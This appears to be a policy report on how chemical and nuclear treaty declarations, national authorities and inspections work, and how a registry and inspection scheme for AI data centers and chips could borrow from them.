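The British authority contacts about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The Act obliges companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to answer the authority's questions and to let OPCW inspectors in.

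A British firm that planned to use several tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical in 2026, for example, had to send the national authority a forecast in 2025 through a secure online database. The authority sent the national forecast to the OPCW in The Hague on 23 September 2025. Early in 2027 the firm will report what it actually used, and the authority must forward that figure by 31 March. The OPCW can then compare the two figures and may choose the site for a visit.

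The United States splits the work between two departments. The State Department is the formal National Authority, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects the forms, and a Commerce official leads the American team that accompanies inspectors, according to BIS's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*. Firms must report the previous year's work with scheduled chemicals by 28 February, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations. That leaves the government about a month to check and combine the forms.

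| What the government sends | Deadline | Britain sent it | The US sent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities in 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 18 March | 17 March (Schedule 1 sites), 28 March (the rest) |
| Schedule 1 forecast for 2026 | 2 October 2025 | 20 August | 30 September |
| Schedule 2 and 3 forecasts for 2026 | 1 November 2025 | 23 September | 29 October |

The British and American authorities both collect more detail than they pass on to the OPCW. In 2025, 253 British organisations supplied figures on small amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, and the OPCW received only the national totals. By comparison, 66 organisations declared unscheduled organic chemicals, nine declared Schedule 2 chemicals and one declared Schedule 1 chemicals. The American rules also distinguish a "declaration", whose details go to the OPCW, from a "report", which counts only towards a total. A compute registry could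 likewise pass on only totals for small clusters. Companies would probably object less, but outsiders couldn't check the totals without seeing the individual entries.

The timing of chemical declarations would suit AI data centers less well. Plants that make unscheduled chemicals file no forecast, so a factory that began work in January 2025 might not be declared to The Hague until March 2026. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish dozens of very large training runs in those 15 months.

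### The nuclear accounts

Nuclear operators report much more often. Each non-nuclear-weapon state with full safeguards must run a national system to account for and control nuclear material, usually inside its nuclear regulator. The office that runs it reports each month's changes in the stock to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month, so a shipment on 1 March must be reported by 30 April. It also sends an itemized list of the material after each physical stocktake.

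The IAEA's model agreement lets the agency adjust its inspections to the quality of the national office, including how independent the office is of the plants it supervises. A registry could copy this rule, which would give governments a reason to keep their offices independent of the industry.

Britain had to build its own system when it left the European Union. The government introduced the bill for it in October 2017, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation took over at the end of 2020. This took about three years, even though Britain already had trained staff and decades of nuclear experience.

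Before that, British operators reported to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which is an exception to the usual reporting chain. Nuclear operators in the EU send their accounts to the European Commission, whose inspectors check them. The Commission can punish a company directly, for example by withdrawing its nuclear material or putting the company under outside management for up to four months. The Commission reports to the IAEA, whose inspectors often visit alongside Euratom's but reach their own conclusions. Euratom also covers civil material in France, which has nuclear weapons.

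In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, longtime rivals that had both stayed out of the NPT, created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear facilities. The IAEA inspects both countries too, under an agreement with them and ABACC. This is the nearest precedent for American and Chinese officials checking each other's data centers. It was an easier case, because relations between Brazil and Argentina had already improved and neither had built a bomb.

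### How well the offices do the job

Almost every member of the CWC has a national authority. The exception is Somalia, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The laws behind the offices are patchier:

| Status in July 2025 | Members (of 193) |
|---|---|
| Laws cover all the basic measures | 130 |
| Laws cover some of them | 36 |
| No law, or none reported | 27 |

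The basic measures are the minimum for a country without any declarable industry. Countries with declarable plants need further rules, and 126 members have adopted at least one of these. Some members with declarable plants haven't reported adopting any. The number of members with all the basic measures has risen from 107 in 2013. But governments supply this information about themselves, and of the 27 without a reported law, only nine answered the OPCW's latest request.

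Changes to the treaty are also slow to reach national law. The nerve agents that members added to Schedule 1 came under the treaty's rules in June 2020. Five years later, 82 members had updated their laws or didn't need to, 12 were working on it, and 99 either hadn't acted or hadn't told the OPCW whether they had. A compute threshold that needed approval from national parliaments would be out of date before most of them had voted. Some countries avoid this delay because their laws refer directly to the treaty's list, and a registry law could do the same.

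Most governments file their annual declarations on time, but some are months late. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 90 governments with something to declare for 2024 had filed by March 2026, 69 of them on time. Belgium was one day late, Indonesia four months and Kuwait almost a year. For 2025, 66 governments met the deadline. Forecasts were more often on time, with 35 of 37 governments meeting the deadline for their 2026 Schedule 2 and 3 forecasts.

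These figures cover only governments that filed. Another 11 reported having nothing to declare for 2024, and the remaining 92 members sent nothing. Many of those probably have no relevant industry, but the list doesn't separate them from governments that should have filed but didn't.

China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to an AI registry, met every deadline in these lists. Ireland and Singapore, which both host many data centers, missed the March 2025 deadline by a few days and warned the OPCW of difficulties in 2026. A few days' delay does no harm to a yearly chemical count, but it would matter for a registry that expected notice of a large cluster before the cluster started running.

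The United States started much later. It ratified the CWC in April 1997, but the Department of Commerce did not issue the rules that bound American companies until 30 December 1999, long after the treaty's 30-day deadline for first declarations.

### One data center, four countries

Responsibility for a chemical declaration is simple to assign because a plant has one host country and usually one operator. The American rules define a plant site partly as being "under one operational control". A contract manufacturer still knows what chemicals it is making for a customer, whereas a cloud company can rent out chips for months without knowing what the customer is computing.

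In a hypothetical but ordinary arrangement, a Malaysian property company owns a building in Johor. A Dutch cloud company leases the building, installs 20,000 H100s and runs them. It rents 12,000 of the chips to a Japanese AI company, which sublets 4,000 of those to a Brazilian start-up for 60 days. The start-up logs in from São Paulo and trains a model.

| Company | What it can truthfully declare | What it knows only from others | Government with the most direct power over it |
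|---|---|---|---|
| Owner (Malaysia) | Address, electrical capacity, name of the leaseholder | Number and type of chips | Malaysia |
| Operator (Netherlands) | Chips, serial numbers, network, who rented how many and for how long | What the renters computed, and whether they sublet | Malaysia for the site, the Netherlands for the company |
| Tenant (Japan) | Its own jobs on 8,000 chips, and the sublease | What the start-up computed | Japan |
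| Remote user (Brazil) | The model, the data and the size of the run | Where the chips are | Brazil |

At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the start-up's run takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold for AI models. But the Malaysian authority could file a complete and honest declaration of the building, the chips and the Dutch operator without mentioning the run or the start-up.

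The American chemical rules exempt sites run by the government, but cover a government-owned site leased to a company that "may independently decide for what purposes to use the facilities". By that test, the Japanese tenant would have to declare what it uses its own 8,000 chips for, and the Brazilian start-up would have to do the same for the other 4,000. The Dutch company would declare only the hardware and the rentals.

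If the duty to declare is split, someone has to match the separate declarations. The CWC's trade reporting offers a model, since the exporting and importing countries both report the same shipments. In the Johor case, each rental could carry a reference number that both the operator and the tenant had to file, and authorities would look into any number that appeared in only one country's records. This works only if Japan and Brazil have joined the scheme and have laws that reach their companies.

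Malaysia can't easily punish a start-up in São Paulo for failing to declare how it uses rented chips. As a cruder remedy, it can forbid data center operators on its soil to rent more than a set number of chips to anyone who hasn't filed a declaration of use, or to allow subletting without one. Operators would then have to cut off customers who refused to file, but Malaysia would still have to take each customer's word for what the chips were used for.

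### Which offices could do it

No office in the four places most likely to host or negotiate such a system has all the powers it would need.

| Place | Office | Powers now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | BIS | Collects chemical declarations, licenses exports of AI chips | No rule in force makes domestic data centers report their chips |
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | Can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, which the Commission can fine | Deals with models, not sites |
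| European Union | The Commission's energy department | Runs Euratom inspections and the database of data center energy use | No mandate to ask about chips or AI |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement with developers | Can't compel anyone |
| China | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Handles chemical declarations, licenses commercial data centers | No mandate over military computing |

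The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the obvious American choice because it already handles chemical declarations and chip export controls. Its chemical rules exempt Defense and Energy Department sites, however, and let other agencies opt out. The Chemical Weapons Convention still covers those sites, so the government must report on them separately. A registry would need a similar arrangement for the Energy Department's national laboratories, which run some of the country's largest supercomputers.

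Unlike the AI Security Institute, the British chemical authority has a law that compels companies to answer and long experience escorting foreign inspectors. Ministers could more easily extend that model by statute than turn a testing institute into a regulator. In China, the ministry already handles both parts of the job, although a separate agency, the Cyberspace Administration, registers public AI services. Of these offices, only the EU's energy department already has staff who inspect private companies in many countries.

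### Would a government protect its own companies?

The main objection to relying on national authorities is that the office filing the declaration belongs to a government that benefits from the industry. This conflict of interest is probably stronger in AI than in chemicals. Few of the 350 organisations on the British list matter to national strategy, whereas an American or Chinese AI authority would supervise a handful of companies whose lead over the other country's companies is a government goal.

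Defenders reply that neither system relies on the national office alone, because international inspectors check its work. Syria's record only partly supports them. The Assad government declared its chemical weapons in 2013, and OPCW staff concluded that the declaration was neither accurate nor complete, but the correction came only after the government fell. On 15 June 2026, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, the new authorities added facilities, munitions and storage sites that the old government had omitted. Syria was also hiding its own weapons program, which is a graver matter than a national office protecting a company.

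South Korea is an example of a national office working as intended. In 2004 the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. It said it had learned of the experiments through inquiries officials made while preparing the fuller declaration required by the IAEA's stronger rules.

Ordinary industry gets few outside inspections. Britain received three OPCW inspections of industrial sites in 2025, so its national authority has to catch most errors itself. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports a return to 241 industry inspections a year, which suggests that British officials don't mind being checked. A government trying to hide its companies' work would have little reason to ask for more inspections, though asking may also be easier when the industry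 has little to hide.

Inspectors could check an AI data center's declared hardware more reliably than its declared use. They can recount the hardware, but for use they may have only records that the company wrote and its government passed on.

Having owners and tenants in different countries makes it harder for a government to shield a company, because a false account of the Johor site would need consistent lies in several countries. The largest American developers can own a site, run it and train their own models there, all under one government, so shielding is mainly a problem for the biggest domestic sites. Cross-border confusion is mainly a problem for rented sites.

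A trial at a rented site could settle the first problem. The operator and every tenant would file separately for a year, and the authorities would measure the share of chip time that no tenant had accounted for. A site with 20,000 H100s running all year would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations, the unexplained share would have to stay below about 16%. For a run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, it would have to stay below about 0.16%, which no system that relies on companies' own filings seems able to achieve.

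Finding out whether a national authority is shielding a company requires a different test, at a site where one company fills every role. An inspector from a rival country would have to recount the chips and compare the result with the authority's file, as Brazilian and Argentine inspectors do with each other's uranium. If the United States and China refused this check even at one site each, neither would have much reason to trust the other's declarations.

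## What a declaration says about a site: design information and inventories

Recounting the chips in a building is useful only if the authority has a record of what should be there and where. In nuclear safeguards, the state first describes the plant on a form called a design information questionnaire, then reports the nuclear material that passes through it. The CWC requires much less from ordinary industry. A plant that makes unscheduled chemicals declares its address, main activities and a broad range for its output, with no floor plan.

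### What the questionnaire asks

The nuclear rules come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for safeguards agreements under the NPT, usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It tells the agency to ask for no more than it needs. For each facility, that means:

- its identity, purpose, capacity and location
- its layout, including where nuclear material sits and how it moves
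- features that matter for counting, sealing or filming the material
- the operator's procedures for measuring and recording it

The IAEA has a separate *Design Information Questionnaire* for each type of plant. The form for reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel and separate the plutonium in it, has 39 questions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which collects the form from American plants eligible for inspection, estimates that it takes 360 hours to complete, or nine weeks of work for one person.

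The operator must answer simple questions, such as the owner's name and the number of shifts, and more detailed ones, such as where material can get stuck inside equipment and how workers make sure that a vessel is empty. It must also fill in a separate sheet for every measurement point, with 19 entries on each, including the expected errors, and explain how it combines those errors into one figure for the plant. Inspectors therefore know how accurate the operator believes its instruments to be before they see any results.

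For an existing plant, the state gives the IAEA design information while the two negotiate the detailed safeguards arrangements. For a new plant, it must do so as early as possible before nuclear material arrives. If the operator later plans a change that matters for safeguards, the state must tell the agency early enough for inspectors to adjust.

### From drawings to a facility attachment

The agency's staff first check the form for gaps. They also draw up an "essential equipment list" of what the plant needs to run, including anything that affects its capabilities (IAEA, 2022). Inspectors then visit, normally with at least a week's notice, and compare the drawings with the building. At a reprocessing plant, for example, they look for an extra pipe that would let plutonium solution bypass a measuring tank. They can best do this during construction, before concrete covers the pipes and radiation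 makes the rooms inaccessible. On later visits, they check that nobody has altered the plant.

The inspectors use the verified design to decide how to divide the plant for accounting, where to measure, when the operator must stop and count everything, and where to put seals and cameras. The agency and the state write these decisions into a facility attachment. Under the model agreement, both sides must try to bring their detailed arrangements into force within 90 days after the main agreement takes effect.

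An attachment also protects the operator. Once the two sides have agreed on the plant's "strategic points", inspectors on routine visits may only go to those points and examine the records. Until then, they may go wherever the state's first report, or an inspection connected with it, shows nuclear material, which gives the government a good reason to finish the negotiation. A compute treaty could copy this rule by letting inspectors into every hall with declared chips until the government had agreed on an attachment for the site.

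Verifying the design should be easier at a data center than at a nuclear facility, since a data center has no radioactive rooms and few hidden pipes. But the inspectors' drawings would go out of date faster, because an operator can reorganize the network without changing the building.

### Iran and modified Code 3.1

The model agreement leaves the exact deadline for submitting a new plant's design information to Code 3.1 of the detailed arrangements. The original version of Code 3.1 required preliminary information 180 days before a state brought nuclear material into the plant, so a government could lawfully spend years building an enrichment plant without telling the IAEA.

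After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear program, the agency's board approved a stricter version in 1992. Modified Code 3.1 requires design information as soon as the government decides to build or authorize a facility, whichever comes first. The board could not impose the change on its own, so the agency exchanged letters with each state.

Iran shows why the deadline matters. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and Iran replied that the 180-day rule did not yet require it to declare the site. Iran accepted the modified code in 2003 but announced in March 2007, after new UN sanctions, that it was suspending implementation. In September 2009 it told the agency about a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom.

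Iran argued that the old 180-day deadline applied again because its parliament had never ratified the modified code, and that it had declared Fordow long before any uranium arrived. The IAEA replied that one side can't suspend the code alone. The model agreement supports the agency, since it provides for changing the detailed arrangements by agreement between the two. In 2009 the agency's own legal adviser considered Iran's conduct inconsistent with those arrangements, but found it hard to call it a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the agency had accepted the 180-day rule for about two decades.

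The two sides also disagreed about when Iran had decided to build Fordow. Iran said it decided in the second half of 2007, after suspending the modified code. Other governments gave the IAEA information that design work had begun in 2006, when Iran still accepted it.

Iran applied the code again from January 2016 under its nuclear deal with six world powers, and stopped in February 2021. In June 2025 it announced another enrichment site. Israel attacked Iran the next day, before inspectors had seen the site.

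Fordow exposes a weakness in the modified code, which ties its deadline to a government's decision. Outsiders can rarely prove when a government made a decision, but they can often see when a truck delivers equipment. A compute registry should therefore tie its deadline to an event that leaves a record with someone else, such as an order for chips or an application for grid power. As a backstop, it could ban chips from undeclared buildings.

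A fixed 180-day notice period would be less lax for data centers than it was for nuclear plants. The AI company xAI said it took 122 days in 2024 to turn a disused factory in Memphis into a site with 100,000 chips. If xAI had needed to file a declaration 180 days before the first chip arrived, it would have been due before work on the building started. But some companies could not describe a site accurately that early.

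One remedy is to begin discussions before the formal filing. Whitlock (2024) describes "safeguards by design", a voluntary practice in which designers consider inspectors' needs from the first plans of a nuclear plant. It does not replace the duty to report. *IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019) recommends early consultation between the agency and governments on design information, especially with the nuclear-weapon states. A data center architect could likewise route all deliveries through one door, which is much cheaper to do at the design stage than after construction.

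### Accounting for plutonium

Once a plant is running, the IAEA checks its material much as an auditor checks a warehouse. The operator divides the plant into material balance areas, zones in which it can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. It takes the measurements at "key measurement points", such as the tank that receives dissolved fuel. Smaller areas make a loss easier to locate, but the operator must measure more transfers.

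At the end of each accounting period, usually about a year, the operator counts or measures what is there and works out the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The table applies the sum to a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and to a data center with 100,000 chips. All the figures are invented.

| | Plutonium (kg) | AI chips |
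|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 | 100,000 |
| Plus receipts | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Minus shipments, including waste | 7,900 | 4,500 |
| Stock according to the books | 600 | 101,500 |
| Minus closing stock, as measured or counted | 560 | 101,380 |
| Unaccounted for | 40 | 120 |

The missing 40 kg of plutonium is five significant quantities, enough in the IAEA's terms for about five bombs, but it is probably not evidence of theft. The glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for closing the material balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant, which here is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. That 1% is a standard deviation, so even without theft, the plant would show a surplus or shortfall of more than 80 kg in about one year out of three.

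If inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a theft and accept a false alarm in 5% of years without one, the theft would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 263 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. The 1% error figure dates from the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better, but even a 0.1% error would equal one significant quantity at this scale.

More frequent material balances make a sudden theft easier to detect. A monthly balance would cover about 670 kg, and 1% of that is less than 7 kg. But a thief who took 0.7 kg a month would have a significant quantity within a year, and each month's loss would be about a tenth of the measurement error. Errors also don't always cancel out. If a badly calibrated tank reads 1% too high every month, the error grows with the total amount measured.

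The model agreement calls accounting a measure of "fundamental importance" but adds containment and surveillance. Containment uses walls, containers and seals to make it hard to remove material unnoticed, and surveillance mostly uses cameras.

### Accounting for chips

Chips are easier to account for because they come in whole units. The glossary distinguishes plants that handle loose material, where some MUF is normal, from areas that hold only separate items, where it should be zero. A count of 400 sealed fuel assemblies in a store should find exactly 400. Likewise, the 120 missing chips in the table can't be a measurement error. Someone has miscounted, failed to record a repair or taken the chips.

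At the speed assumed in earlier sections, 120 chips would need about 26 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but 96 days to perform 10²⁴. A government could therefore ignore the 120-chip gap in the table if it worried only about the largest training runs, but not if it had signed the MIRI draft. If chips were as hard to measure as plutonium, a 1% error at this site would be 1,000 chips, more than eight times the gap.

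The difficulty is that the chips keep moving. If 3% of them failed in a year, which is an illustrative rate, staff would replace 3,000, or about eight a day. They would send some back to the manufacturer, scrap others and move some to another building. An operator who wanted to hide working chips could do it within this traffic, using tricks that already worry nuclear inspectors:

| Trick in the IAEA's glossary | Version for chips | Possible check |
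|---|---|---|
| Overstating what left the plant | Recording working chips as scrap | Keep failed chips until an inspector has seen them destroyed |
| Understating what arrived | Leaving a delivery out of the records | Compare with the manufacturer's shipping records |
| Replacing fuel with dummies | Filling racks with dead or older chips | Test the identity of a random sample |
| Borrowing material during an inspection | Bringing in chips from another site | Test several sites on the same day |

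A serial number printed on a case is weak proof of identity because it is easy to copy. Software can read a number from inside the chip, but the operator controls that software. A stronger test uses the private key that Nvidia builds into each of its recent data center chips. The inspector sends a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A dead chip can't produce the right signature, and neither can an older one with a different key. The test fails if someone has extracted the key.

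Inspectors could detect large diversions with a moderate amount of work by testing a random sample of chips. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were fakes, a sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. For the same chance, inspectors would need to test about 2,500 chips if 120 were fakes, and about 17,000 if 16 were fakes, the size of cluster that the MIRI draft regulates. A strict treaty would therefore probably need automatic tests of the whole site.

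### Counts, cameras and location checks

The proposals that circulated in 2025 rely on much the same tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart 2024), which appeared online in June 2025, describes a low-tech method and a high-tech one. In the low-tech method, foreign inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately if they gave inspectors access.

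The high-tech method checks a chip's location by timing its replies to messages from servers around the world. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server gets a reply within 5 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip can't be more than 500 km away. This would show that the chip was still in the right part of the world without revealing which building it was in, and some governments would prefer that. But an operator who extracted the chip's key could leave a small decoy near the server to reply in its place and ship the chip elsewhere. Preventing this would require better protection against tampering in new chips, or an added processor for old ones.

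Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips and their supply chain rather than looking for secret buildings. They expect developers to get better at training models across many sites, and think that even groups of about 5,000 chips could matter. This weakens the case for treating the building as the basic unit of the registry. The nuclear system already addresses this problem, because the IAEA keeps a single inventory of all the nuclear material in a country in addition to the attachments for individual facilities. A compute registry could similarly give every chip one entry that followed it from site to site.

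Cameras and seals would work less well in a data center than in a fuel store. At a power reactor, inspectors can seal the core and leave it until the next refueling, which may be 18 months away. In a data center, a technician who replaces eight chips a day would have to break a server rack's seal for each replacement, unless the site kept a locked stock of complete spare servers. A camera can show a technician removing a box, but not whether the chip inside still works.

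The better arrangement would put the controls where chips move. The operator could treat the loading dock, the repair room and the computer halls as separate balance areas. Cameras would cover the doors between them, and staff would scan each chip that passed through. The halls would need few cameras. The model agreement lets the IAEA install its own equipment and seals only where the detailed arrangements provide for it, and AI companies would surely ask for the same protection.

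Building inspections have less support than chip counts. Baker and colleagues include checks of a data center's design only among their supplementary methods. They are right that a floor plan shows very little about how chips are being used, but accounting for the chips still requires a verified plan, because a camera on the loading dock would miss chips moved through a second, undeclared dock.

### A questionnaire for a compute cluster

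A form for data centers could be much shorter than the reprocessing one. The draft below is an illustration based on the IAEA's headings.

| Heading | What the operator would state | Could an inspector confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and purpose | Owner, operator, address, and whether the site trains models, answers requests or both | Ownership and address, yes. Purpose, no, because the operator can change it by loading other software |
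| Chip types and numbers | Model, serial number and hall of every AI chip, including spares | Yes, by testing a random sample |
| Internal network | Speed of the links and the largest number of chips that can work on one job | Mostly. Switches and cables are visible, but software can regroup the chips |
| Power and cooling | Grid connection, transformers, generators, cooling capacity, normal and peak use | Yes, from the equipment and the grid company's meters |
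| External connections | Every data line that leaves the building, its capacity and where it ends | Partly. The lines are visible, but capacity depends on equipment at both ends |
| Planned expansion | Chips on order, grid power requested, building permits | Partly. Officials hold the permits and power requests, and chip sellers would have to confirm orders |
| Records | How staff log deliveries, repairs, moves and scrap | Yes, by following a sample of chips through the logs |
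| Monitoring points | Doors, docks and racks suitable for cameras or seals | Yes, on a walk through the building |

Krawec's version of the inventory would also itemize ordinary processors, memory, storage and cooling equipment. A registry probably doesn't need that much detail. Serial numbers for the AI chips and totals for everything else would let inspectors check whether the declaration makes sense, and each extra entry is another chance for the operator to make a mistake.

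The headings are most useful in combination. A site with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 servers that each draw up to about 10 kilowatts, so it needs about 125 megawatts plus cooling. If the transformers and cooling plant could support 300 megawatts, the operator would have to explain the difference. It might be planning to expand, in which case the extra chips should be listed under planned expansion, or it might have another hall that the declaration leaves out.

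In the nuclear system, the essential equipment list covers equipment that limits what a site can do. A state could hide a few centrifuges more easily than the power supply for a much larger plant. For a data center, the list would include transformers, cooling units and the main network switches, which set an upper limit on the site's capacity and change less often than the chips.

### What the CWC asks for instead

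The chemical treaty has its own site documents, called facility agreements. They specify how often inspectors come, how intensively they inspect and what procedures they follow, but they don't set up continuous accounts like those in a nuclear plant. The requirement depends on the tier:

| Tier | Is a facility agreement required? |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Yes |
| Schedule 2 | Yes, within 90 days of the first inspection, unless the government and the OPCW agree that they don't need one |
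| Schedule 3 and OCPFs | Only if the inspected government asks for one |

The OPCW conducts most of its industry inspections at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, where no site-specific document is compulsory and inspectors rely on the general procedures in the treaty's annex. This avoids a great deal of negotiation and suits visits that last a day or so and may not recur for decades.

A data center with 100,000 chips, cameras and constant monitoring needs its own attachment, because inspectors have to know in advance which doors to watch. A site with 3,000 chips that inspectors might visit once in 30 years doesn't need one, and negotiating thousands of them would take up most of an agency's staff. The CWC's tiers are the better guide to which sites should have an attachment, though its contents are better modeled on the nuclear version.

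### Can an attachment keep up with a cluster?

A chemical reactor or a nuclear plant may run for decades with only a few major changes, but AI clusters change much faster. After building its Memphis site in 122 days, xAI said it doubled the number of chips to 200,000 in another 92. The IAEA's model agreement allows almost exactly that long for bringing detailed arrangements into force. If negotiators had started when the first cluster opened and met that deadline, their arrangements would have covered only half the chips at the site.

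The CWC's rules for Schedule 1 facilities would have been slower still, because a government must give the OPCW 180 days' notice of planned changes to what it has declared about them. That much notice is reasonable for a laboratory that makes a few kilograms of warfare agent for research, but xAI doubled its cluster in about half that time.

An attachment could still work if it left out everything that changes quickly. It would cover the doors and docks, the boundaries of the balance areas, the positions of cameras, the method for sampling chips and the format of reports. The operator would record the number of chips in a separate register and update it as chips arrived and left. In nuclear safeguards, the attachment already describes the measurement points while monthly reports record the material. The model agreement also lets the two sides change the detailed arrangements without amending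 the agreement.

The attachment would then need a rule for when the operator must file a new questionnaire, such as whenever capacity grows by more than 10%. At a site of 100,000 chips, that rule would allow up to 10,000 extra chips between filings. Those chips would need about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a register updated every 90 days, as the MIRI draft proposes, would list them before they could finish. But 10,000 chips can perform 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day, so only immediate registration would help with runs of that size.

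Changes other than growth matter too. The UK Government's (2026) draft revision of its nuclear safeguards rules has a separate provision for changes to a facility's purpose, type, category of nuclear material or design capacity. The equivalents for a data center would be a faster internal network, a new high-capacity line to another site, or a different generation of chips. Any of these could make a cluster much more useful for training, so each should trigger a new filing even if the number of chips stays the same.

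## What inspectors can learn by visiting a site

Inspectors compare the building with its declaration. At chemical and nuclear plants, they also look for signs of undeclared activity in the equipment and in traces of material. A data center would offer much less evidence of both kinds.

### An OPCW inspection

The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for British firms, explains what happens when the OPCW inspects a plant. At a site that makes unscheduled chemicals, the visit runs like this:

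1. The OPCW notifies the national authority five days ahead. Officials phone the company at once and confirm the inspectors' names, their arrival time and the focus of the visit in writing.
2. Two to four inspectors usually come. British officials meet them at an airport and check their equipment, which travels in sealed bags, against an approved list.
3. The company briefs the team for up to three hours on the site's layout, products and safety rules. Companies don't declare their manufacturing processes, so the inspectors arrive knowing little about the plant.
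4. The inspectors say which buildings they want to see, and staff show them around. They typically ask for production plants and control rooms, but also for disused plants, waste treatment, warehouses, the first-aid room and the security office.
5. They compare the declaration with production logs, invoices and stock counts.
6. Occasionally, they ask for chemical samples.
7. Within 24 hours of finishing, they write up their preliminary findings. The company and the national authority can correct mistakes and point out trade secrets before anyone signs.

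Inspectors may work on site for no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to an extension. They get up to 96 hours at a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals.

Under the treaty's verification annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the general aim of inspecting these plants is to check that activities match the declaration. The "particular aim" is to verify that the site has no Schedule 1 chemical and, especially, that nobody is making one. This narrow check doesn't require inspectors to judge whether the plant is dangerous or its owners trustworthy. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no place in an ordinary factory, so if inspectors found one, such as sarin, the company could hardly dispute what it meant.

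Inspectors track some chemicals more closely than others. At sites with scheduled chemicals, they calculate a mass balance from purchases, production, sales, consumption, waste and stocks. Suppose an ink maker starts the year with 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol, buys 60, uses 52 and ends with 9. Four tonnes are missing, enough to make about 5 tonnes of mustard gas, so the inspectors would look for waste records or a bookkeeping error that explains the gap. At a plant that makes only unscheduled chemicals, they check only the previous year's total output. A company there could divert some of its product without changing any figure that the inspectors check.

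The final report can mark three kinds of problem:

- "Gather further information" covers small errors, such as an outdated owner's name, which the company fixes in its next declaration.
- An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious, for example a plant that the company should have declared and didn't. The national authority has to follow it up, usually by sending a corrected declaration.
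- An "uncertainty" means that inspectors couldn't reach a conclusion, because the site lacked adequate records or didn't give them enough access to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals.

Uncertainties are very rare and get a lot of attention, because they suggest to every other member that the country isn't complying. In Britain the company could also face prosecution.

Chemical industry inspections are now routine. India had hosted 393 by the end of November 2024, including 226 at plants that make unscheduled chemicals, according to *Verification*, a page by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

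### An IAEA inspection

Nuclear inspectors spend more of their time measuring. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes their regular work at declared facilities as measuring material, checking the layout and running surveillance. At an enrichment plant, during the operator's yearly stocktake, they would typically:

1. compare the operator's books with the reports that the government sent to the IAEA
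2. count the cylinders of uranium and check the serial numbers of a random sample
3. weigh some cylinders and hold a gamma-ray detector against them to measure the enrichment
4. take small amounts of uranium for laboratory analysis
5. check that nobody has broken the agency's seals, and review its camera footage
6. wipe surfaces with squares of cotton cloth and send the cloths to a laboratory

Each check can detect problems that another would miss. For example, an operator could fill a cylinder with natural uranium and label it as 4% enriched. The cylinder would pass a count and a weighing, but the detector would pick up too little uranium-235. Inspectors needn't measure a cylinder again if the seal they put on it last year is intact.

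Swipe samples, which inspectors take by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, are the IAEA's best tool for finding activity that the operator didn't declare. Enrichment plants handle uranium as a gas. A little escapes when workers connect or disconnect equipment, reacts with moisture in the air and settles as dust. A grain a thousandth of a millimeter across weighs a few trillionths of a gram, yet a laboratory can measure what share of its uranium is uranium-235. One grain can show that somebody enriched uranium beyond the declared level, but not how much they made.

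### Equipment as evidence

Many of chemical inspectors' questions concern safety. The UK government tells companies to expect questions about vapor filters, toxic gas detectors, high-security fences, waste treatment, the medicines in the first-aid room and the nearest hospital. Inspectors also ask how many of the plant's reactors resist corrosion because they are lined with glass or made of a nickel alloy such as Hastelloy.

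The questions make sense because making sarin involves hydrogen fluoride, which corrodes many metals, and because a small leak of sarin could kill the workers. A nerve agent plant therefore needs corrosion-resistant vessels, ventilation that traps vapor, a way to destroy lethal waste, and antidotes. A factory making an ordinary solvent would have little reason to pay for all of these.

At an enrichment plant, inspectors can learn the most from the pipes. One centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so operators connect many into a cascade, in which each stage feeds the next. Feeding the output of one cascade into another produces higher enrichment, and inspectors can often see the pipes that connect them. The equivalent sign at a reprocessing plant is shielding, because spent fuel is so radioactive that workers have to handle it by remote control from behind thick walls.

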